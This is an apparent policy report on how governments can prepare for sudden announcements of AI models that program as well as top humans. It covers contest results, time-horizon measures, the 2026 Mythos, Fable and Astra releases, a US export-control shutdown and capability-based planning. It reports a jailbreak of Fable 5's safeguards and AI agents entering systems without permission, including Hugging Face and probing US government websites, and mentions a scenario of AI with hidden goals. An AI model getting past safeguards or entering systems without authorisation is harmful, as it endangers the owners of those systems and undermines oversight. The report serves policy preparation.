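# How governments can prepare for a sudden announcement of an AI model that programs as well as the best humans

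## What it means for a model to match the best programmers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it, although elsewhere in computing "developer" often means a human programmer. Frontier models answer questions, draft documents and write computer programs. Governments watch their programming ability closely because so much runs on software.

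A contingency plan is a written agreement, made in advance, on who will do what, and under which authority, if a particular event occurs. In this case, the event is a developer announcing, with little warning, that its new model programs as well as the best humans. Each step of the plan needs a trigger, an observable condition that starts it. "As well as the best humans" is a poor trigger because a developer could mean at least three things by it: that the model can win programming contests, that it can complete software tasks without help that take a skilled person days or weeks, or that it can do a senior engineer's whole job, including the parts that involve little programming. By November 2026, models had won the contests and were completing ever longer tasks, but there was still little evidence that they could do the whole job.

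### Programming contests

In a programming contest, entrants have several hours to solve a few short, exactly specified problems. A computer runs each program against hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two best-known events. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school pupils compete alone. The 2025 event had six problems worth 100 points each, and partial solutions earned some of the points. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours and get credit only for programs that pass every test. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's strongest contest programmers to its World Tour Finals.

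Between such events, programmers are ranked by ratings. Codeforces, a website that holds frequent contests, rates its users much as chess federations rate players. If two entrants have ratings A and B, the first has an expected chance of 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) of finishing ahead, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, presented in 2022, generated huge numbers of candidate programs, filtered them, and placed near the middle of the field in Codeforces contests. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its new o3 model had a Codeforces rating of about 2,700, which very few humans reach. At the IOI, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024; a year later it ranked behind only five of 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's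 system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. In the summer of 2025, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model in AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. Problems in a heuristic contest have no single right answer, so entrants compete to find the best approximate solution.

OpenAI won both finals of the July 2026 rematch. Under the rules on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* page, contestants in the heuristic final had two days to work on one problem. The organisers had picked a problem that they expected to favour humans, but OpenAI still won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed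 that this was hard to estimate. In the algorithm final, where answers must be exact, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, though several of its attempts at the two hardest had failed in the first two hours. It earned all 8,300 points available, based on the values listed on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* page, while the human runner-up scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier its systems could not have solved most of the set.

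A month later Nvidia, the chip company, ran its own system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest. Ficek and colleagues report that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives.

Nvidia's method matters for interpreting later announcements because much of the score came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. For each problem, the model first wrote 200 candidate programs. The harness threw out invalid ones, grouped the rest by similarity and submitted ten representatives. It then returned the judge's scores and the most useful partial solutions to the model for another round. In the fifth and last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, and the harness ran them on test inputs, ranked them and submitted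 the best ten, which used up the contest's limit of 50 submissions. On the IOI 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points, an earlier version of the model scored 304 with a single try at each problem and 502 after five rounds of up to 200 candidates each.

Models have reached the top of contest programming, though Nvidia's result is easier to doubt than OpenAI's. Nvidia's run was unofficial, the IOI did not supervise it, and it used as many as 760 high-end processors, so the paper does not describe it as a comparison on equal resources. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event, but its system competed in the organiser's own contest alongside the finalists. The computing bill matters less to governments, because it limits who can use an ability at first but does not make the ability less real.

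However, models have reached this level in an unusual kind of programming. Dębiak described AtCoder's algorithm problems as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Much ordinary engineering requires less thinking but is harder to implement.

### Long software tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, compares models with people on longer tasks, mostly in software. It rates each task by how long skilled people take to finish it, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish or fail a ten-hour task in minutes.

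The number comes from a fitted curve. In the usual version, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Put p at 80% and the formula gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). Suppose β is 1: a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours then has an 80% horizon of only 5. A plan that uses a time horizon as a trigger has to name the success rate as well, or the developer will choose the flattering one.

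The difficulty of a tenfold gain in time horizon also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

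METR's first chart, in 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months; for more recent models, the doubling time is closer to four months. METR's 20 November update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human completion times for the added long tasks are estimates, which is another reason to be cautious about the largest figures.

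No point on this scale corresponds to the best programmer. The scale measures tasks by how long they take people, and a good engineer with enough time can finish a task of almost any length. A developer might announce a horizon of a week or of three months, so whoever writes the plan must decide beforehand which length would change what the government does. Models already do long tasks when a computer can check the work, though how long and how reliably keeps changing.

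### A senior engineer's whole job

Senior engineers decide what is worth building. They also work on old code that few people understand, settle disputes over requirements, review colleagues' work, and take responsibility when a system fails. No automatic test measures all of this, so evidence that a model matches them has to come from open-ended trials and from the results companies get when they use models.

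In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely explanation, relayed by Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, works best where a machine can confirm success at once. For example, Nvidia trained its smaller contest model with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for anything else. No such signal exists for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to arrive.

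METR examined work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff used the models mainly as assistants and not as replacements, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success, measured internally, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied.

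Naam's argument deserves weight because it rests on actual use. But staff tend to give harder work to better models, which would keep the measured horizon down even as the models improved. His data also include little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. The cautious reading is that models do large parts of an engineer's work under supervision, and that nobody has yet shown one doing the whole job.

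Another contest victory, then, would tell a government almost nothing new about what models can do. It could still be news if the winner were far cheaper to run, or came from a developer that nobody had counted among the leaders. An announcement about long tasks would add something if it brought much higher reliability, or success on work that no machine can check. The large step would be a model that a company could leave in charge of a software system for months, with field results from outside the developer to support the claim. (Published scores can mislead at every level.)

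### Three dates that a plan must keep apart

A model exists inside the company before anyone outside hears of it. As soon as it exists, the developer can use it for its own research, and a thief can steal it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a developer with good security can respond to a dangerous ability by delaying release, but delay achieves little once a foreign power has a copy. Outsiders know little about this period. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, holds that companies keep unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. METR's work at Anthropic partly supports him. METR estimated a higher rate of progress at the company than Anthropic's published figure because it counted unreleased models.

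The announcement comes next, and the gap between it and the other two dates varies widely. OpenAI unveiled o3 for further testing in December 2024, with public release to follow later. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib noted in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (2024) that the company had not finished its safety tests. The gap was far shorter at AtCoder in July 2026. Minaiev described the winning model as comparable to GPT-5.6, and The Decoder reported the victory the same week that GPT-5.6 was due for release.

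Other people can then use the model, though they may not all get access at once. In a staged release, the developer gives the model first to selected users, such as the defenders of critical systems, and later to others. A government or defender has early access if it can use a model before its public release. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer cannot withdraw access afterwards. Nvidia planned to publish its contest model as an open-weight model.

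Most protective work has to happen between the announcement and general use. Governments that plan to start at general release lose that time. Even those that plan to start at the announcement are wrongly assuming that nobody has used the model before then, because the developer will have.

### Why governments care

The most urgent reason to prepare is security. Software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed, and an attacker who finds one can often use it to break into every system that runs the same program. A model that programs very well can quickly find such flaws and write code to exploit them, though defenders can also use it to find and repair them first. Winter and Bullock (April 2026) use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as their example. This danger can arise before a model can do a senior engineer's whole job, because models improve fastest at tasks with checkable results,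 and an attack on a computer either works or fails.

Much of AI research is programming, as people write training code, run experiments and fix what breaks. If models take over more of this work, the next model may arrive sooner and help build the one after it, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Governments would then have less time to respond. A government that plans for a year between major advances could face two before it first reviews its plan. How far the process goes depends heavily on judgment, because people or models must still choose which experiments are worth running.

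Many people also make their living by programming. A model that completes long tasks cheaply could lead employers to hire fewer programmers well before it could entirely replace any one of them. Newcomers might be affected first, because they often get the well-defined tasks. Governments would see the effects in unemployment claims, tax receipts and demand for retraining. These effects would build over months or years, so they call for different officials and deadlines than a security emergency does.

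## What governments did when such models were announced in 2026

In 2026 governments faced the security danger well before the slower effects. Developers announced the models that brought this danger as unusually good at breaking into software, not as equals of the best programmers. Yet Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview, its spring model, to attack computers. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

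Three such announcements came between April and September. US officials responded to Mythos Preview with warnings and to its successors with a shutdown. OpenAI itself announced the limits on GPT-6 Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On Tuesday 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers without security training had set it to work overnight and woken to a working attack. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

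The news was less sudden in Washington than elsewhere. Anthropic had briefed senior officials and important companies beforehand, according to a source cited in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters report published by RTÉ. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about their models' security in the days before the release.

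That same Tuesday, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), met the chief executives of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank was already part of Project Glasswing. Regulators consider all these banks important to the stability of the financial system. The government was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute, and some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and not the company.

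The meeting came together at short notice partly because most of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for other meetings. In another week, it might have taken a day or more to arrange.

Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to understand the risk and protect their systems. The meeting gave the bankers a reason to hurry, but apparently few new instructions. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported an order, a deadline or a list of flaws to repair, and none of the examples Anthropic had published concerned banks in particular. A week later the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to install security patches faster, check their suppliers, limit access inside their networks and get better at detecting intruders, but conceded that none of this advice was new.

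It was also unclear who had decided to hold the model back. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser at the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to delay public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the delay as its own choice, to give defenders time. If Hassett was right, the government had something like an informal veto and wasn't just relying on the company's goodwill. The government and Anthropic didn't need to settle this while they both wanted the delay.

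Authorities in other countries also began by meeting with banks. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with bank and insurance executives, Bloomberg reported. A central bank can hold such a meeting without access to the model, but to find out which of its country's systems are at risk, it needs access or a partner who has it.

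Many governments and companies abroad therefore asked Anthropic to let them join Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the first 12 partners as American technology and financial firms. About 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. Later in the spring, Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. In practice, a foreign bank or ministry that wanted to check its software with the model now needed both Anthropic's agreement and the US government's consent.

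That arrangement soon went wrong. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off quickly once the government asked. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post reported that the episode damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies. It also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next launch.

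Much of the way the US government organised its response was new. Horizon points out that the Treasury had not been a leading department on AI before Mythos. Bessent became one of the government's most active voices on AI because he worried about the banks. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons. On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who did not usually handle AI policy day to day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a possible thaw. By June there was friction between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was holding his own technical meetings, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Personal contact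 had made a quick response possible, but it was still not clear who would decide when the next model came.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show such models to the government before release. The review process did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out.

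Officials nevertheless knew that Fable was coming. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. If the Post's report about the NSA is right, the lack of objection did not reflect an agreed view.

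#### Thursday 11 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the shutdown. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards with prompts. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback.

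Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers, and did not single out Fable. But at least five more companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, and the government stayed focused on Anthropic.

#### Friday 12 June

In the morning Wiles, Cairncross, Bessent and other senior officials met to decide what to do. A White House official told Politico that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, and officials felt they had proof.

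Accounts of the next few hours conflict. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that the company offered other executives in the meantime, and that he was on the phone with officials within an hour and a quarter. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it would not describe. Administration officials said they spent hours pleading with Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

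At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed government approval before it could make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had taken both models offline.

The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the evening letter. Axios' account, in which the deadline came first, is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls, and because Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to comply after the letter arrived. Both sides could be partly right. If the ultimatum came at 1 pm, nearly three hours passed between its expiry and the letter, which is enough time for a good deal of pleading. Either way, Anthropic had at most an afternoon's notice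 of a legal order about a product released three days earlier.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Some of its own employees were also foreign nationals. Anthropic kept its older models running, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws lost access to it, as did any would-be attackers.

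#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied, but it disputed the evidence and the procedure. Lutnick's letter contained no details of the threat. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted mostly of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws the company had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for this, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they followed a clear statutory process.

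Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the response was disproportionate. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, replied publicly that the jailbreak was neither simple nor trivial. Others felt Anthropic had brought this on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who pointed out that the company had spent months telling the world how dangerous its product was.

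Outsiders cannot settle the technical dispute, because the NSA's assessment is not public and Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests. Still, Anthropic's case grew stronger over the following weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But it reported that every other model the company tried could do the same, and that evaluators at the Commerce Department, whose secretary had signed the order, considered the safeguards extremely strong.

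The officials' position was more reasonable than it sounds. A major technology company had warned them, their own experts supported the warning, and the developer would not pause while they looked further. But they had no rule, agreed before the launch, for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the model was taken offline. Anthropic conceded that neither developers nor governments had such a standard.

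#### The way back

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks ended without agreement two days later, but by 18 June the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. That figure comes from *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

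In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use to the government and work with officials on how it would release future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests from ordinary users more often.

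Allied governments had played no part in Washington's decision to cut off access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its launch, but British users still lost the model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build its own AI. American defenders got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to widen access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

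OpenAI had received no such letter, but after what had happened to Anthropic, an informal government request was apparently enough to make it limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two weeks earlier, in June, an administration official had told Axios that other developers' models were not a threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported the restriction on 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 began to return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not consider the process optimal. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

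The administration improvised by turning to export controls within two weeks of publishing its policy on advanced models. Horizon observes that neither the executive order of 2 June nor the accompanying national security memorandum mentioned such controls. The Commerce Department had until then aimed its AI export controls mainly at chips and other hardware.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave more public warning about its next flagship model. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at that level.

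Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI announced each of these steps itself, and no user lost a model that they already had. Governments had 27 days between the first public statement and the start of the rollout, enough time to warn the operators of critical systems and ask for access. But they depended throughout on the judgment of OpenAI, which wrote the framework, decided that Astra had crossed the line, and chose who would get the full version.

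Google made a similar choice on 30 September, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limited first releases had been unusual in April but were becoming normal among the leading developers.

### Incidents without an announcement

Between July and October, governments also had to deal with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, entering systems without permission. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites, according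 to the Associated Press. Written commitments followed, including an agreement with Trump in which leading developers promised to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The incidents are a strong argument for governments to have a response plan, which the agreement does not provide. Such a plan should cover more than product launches, because none of these incidents began with one.

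### November and December

November brought more releases than any of these months, but apparently no repeat of the events of June. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, three Gemini 4 models to 10–18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Anthropic kept the division it had introduced in June, with Fable for general use and Mythos for organisations that pass its checks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

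The closest event to another Mythos announcement came two days later, and involved discoveries made by AI rather than a new model. On 2 December the NSA warned that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove that a website is genuine. The NSA called the threat significant, but said in a second statement, written with Cairncross's office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, that recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports both statements.

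Late that night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that the companies had been briefed on something serious and could not yet give details. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* describes the government's statements as conflicting. Strictly speaking they are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but staff at a hospital or tax office who read both that evening would have struggled to tell whether they had days or years to act.

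This time officials and companies coordinated before the public heard, and they pointed organisations to a specific remedy. They also faced the problem that a model's discoveries can spread even if the company never releases the model. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical advance against encryption that it had made with unreleased Claude models, though it said nobody could yet use the finding for a practical attack.

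### The three cases compared

In the table, warning time is how much notice the people who had to act received, so it differs from the time between a model's announcement and its release.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning time** | Private briefings for officials before 7 April; no public warning | Officials knew of the launch in advance; Anthropic had an afternoon at most before the order, including a 90-minute ultimatum by its account | 27 days from OpenAI's first public statement to the start of the rollout |
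| **First actor** | Anthropic, then the Treasury and the Federal Reserve | Amazon, then the White House and the Commerce Department | OpenAI |
| **Instrument used** | The company's limited release; an urgent meeting with banks | Export controls, imposed by letter | The company's own staged release and safeguards |
| **Who lost access** | Nobody, because the public never had it | Every customer worldwide, including Americans | Nobody; most users never got the full cyber abilities |
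| **Time to resolution** | Nine weeks until a version for general use | 14 days to partial access for US organisations, 18 to the end of the controls | Two days from the "Critical" designation to the start of the rollout |

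## Choosing scenarios and listing what government must be able to do

The three launches of 2026 had little in common. Officials who had planned for a repeat of April would have known in June which banks to call, but not how to decide whether to take a model away from its users. If they had then planned for a repeat of June, they would have had an order ready in September for a model that its developer was already restricting.

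A government facing this kind of uncertainty can prepare in detail for the most likely event, or it can build response capabilities that would help in many different events. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, stated as an action on a target, such as "restrict access to a deployed model". For sudden AI announcements, the second approach is better for choosing what to build, but detailed scenarios are still useful for checking whether those capabilities would work in time.

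### The wrong pandemic

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show what can go wrong with the first approach. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) notes that influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered one type of pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that officials virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. The preparations had not allowed for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Britain also lacked a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand in an emergency, though such a system would have helped against many diseases.

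Few people foresaw the problem. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a government review had praised Britain's "world-leading capabilities" a year before the pandemic.

There is still a reasonable case for planning for specific events, because money is limited and ministers must choose between, for example, flood barriers and vaccine stocks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This keeps preparations in proportion and gives planners a definite scenario to test. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services.

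UK planners were right to worry about influenza, but they should have considered other diseases too. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), they have since widened the pandemic scenario to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are also reviewing the whole method, partly so that they can consider several scenarios for a single risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027.

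The defence is much weaker for AI announcements. Planners can draw on the records of several influenza pandemics, but they have only a few months' experience of models that can break into most software. Any estimate of which announcement is most likely would be largely guesswork.

### Where AI fits in Britain's plans

The 2026 risk register covers 95 risks. Most are acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Officials score these for impact and likelihood, estimating likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five years for others. Chronic risks, which do their damage gradually over many years, are on a separate list that includes AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In February an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. A minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026),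 pointed out that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk. The edition published in July kept that label.

The label "chronic" suits the loss of programming jobs, but it fits poorly with an announcement that gives officials an afternoon to act. The register lists cyberattacks as acute risks, and according to its guide, AI makes them faster and easier. The register therefore gives departments good reason to plan for an attack, but less reason to plan for the days before one, when someone must decide whether to ask for access to the model or warn hospitals.

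The UK already checks its response capabilities through the National Capabilities Assessment, which compares 23 of them with the government's worst-case scenarios. In 2026, a dedicated team challenged the assessment's findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the assessment is currently the only way the UK could prepare for a sudden AI crisis, but that it has no AI scenarios.

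The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) could supply some of the background. It describes five possible versions of 2030, based on six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, who has access to it and how far countries cooperate. The Office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each one.

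In the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, but AI outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every kind of mental work and has hidden goals. A department can therefore prepare for a model that programs as well as the best humans without deciding which forecast it believes.

Mengesha and colleagues object that these scenarios explore possible worlds without working out what government must be able to do. That is true, but the Office designed them that way. It asks each department to work out what each world would mean for its own area, so there is no list of actions until the departments have done this.

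### From scenarios to a list of actions

In capability-based planning, planners collect many possible events and list what the government would have to do in each. Defence and disaster agencies have used this approach for decades. Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce adapted it to AI.

The team began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes. The cyber questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each. If several fitted, they chose the most severe.

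Filling every combination stops planners from collecting only the crises they already worry about. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios drawn up in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. The choice of axes also introduces bias, but anyone can see which questions the team asked and suggest others. Four kinds of crisis with eight combinations each should make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently stayed empty.

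The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each an action paired with a target. For example, "contain deployment" means cutting off a model that people are already using. Planners have to be precise to use this format, so "improve AI security" would not qualify, because no official could carry it out on a given day.

Raters next answer five questions about each capability and each scenario. The first three are yes-or-no gates, and the other two use three-point scales.

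| Rating | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicable** | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no (after a no, the rater leaves the rest blank) |
| **Deployable** | Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| **Necessary** | Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it? | Yes or no |
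| **Effectiveness** | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (it alters the course of the crisis) |
| **Side effects** | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who faced little of the risk) |

Raters write down their reasons before they give a score. They must also decide when in the scenario the government acts, because early action usually works better and late action is easier to improvise. To find the earliest moment, they step through the scenario until a need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action can reach its target. This matters for unreleased models, because a government cannot restrict a model it has never heard of, however strong its legal powers.

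A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. The paper's "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

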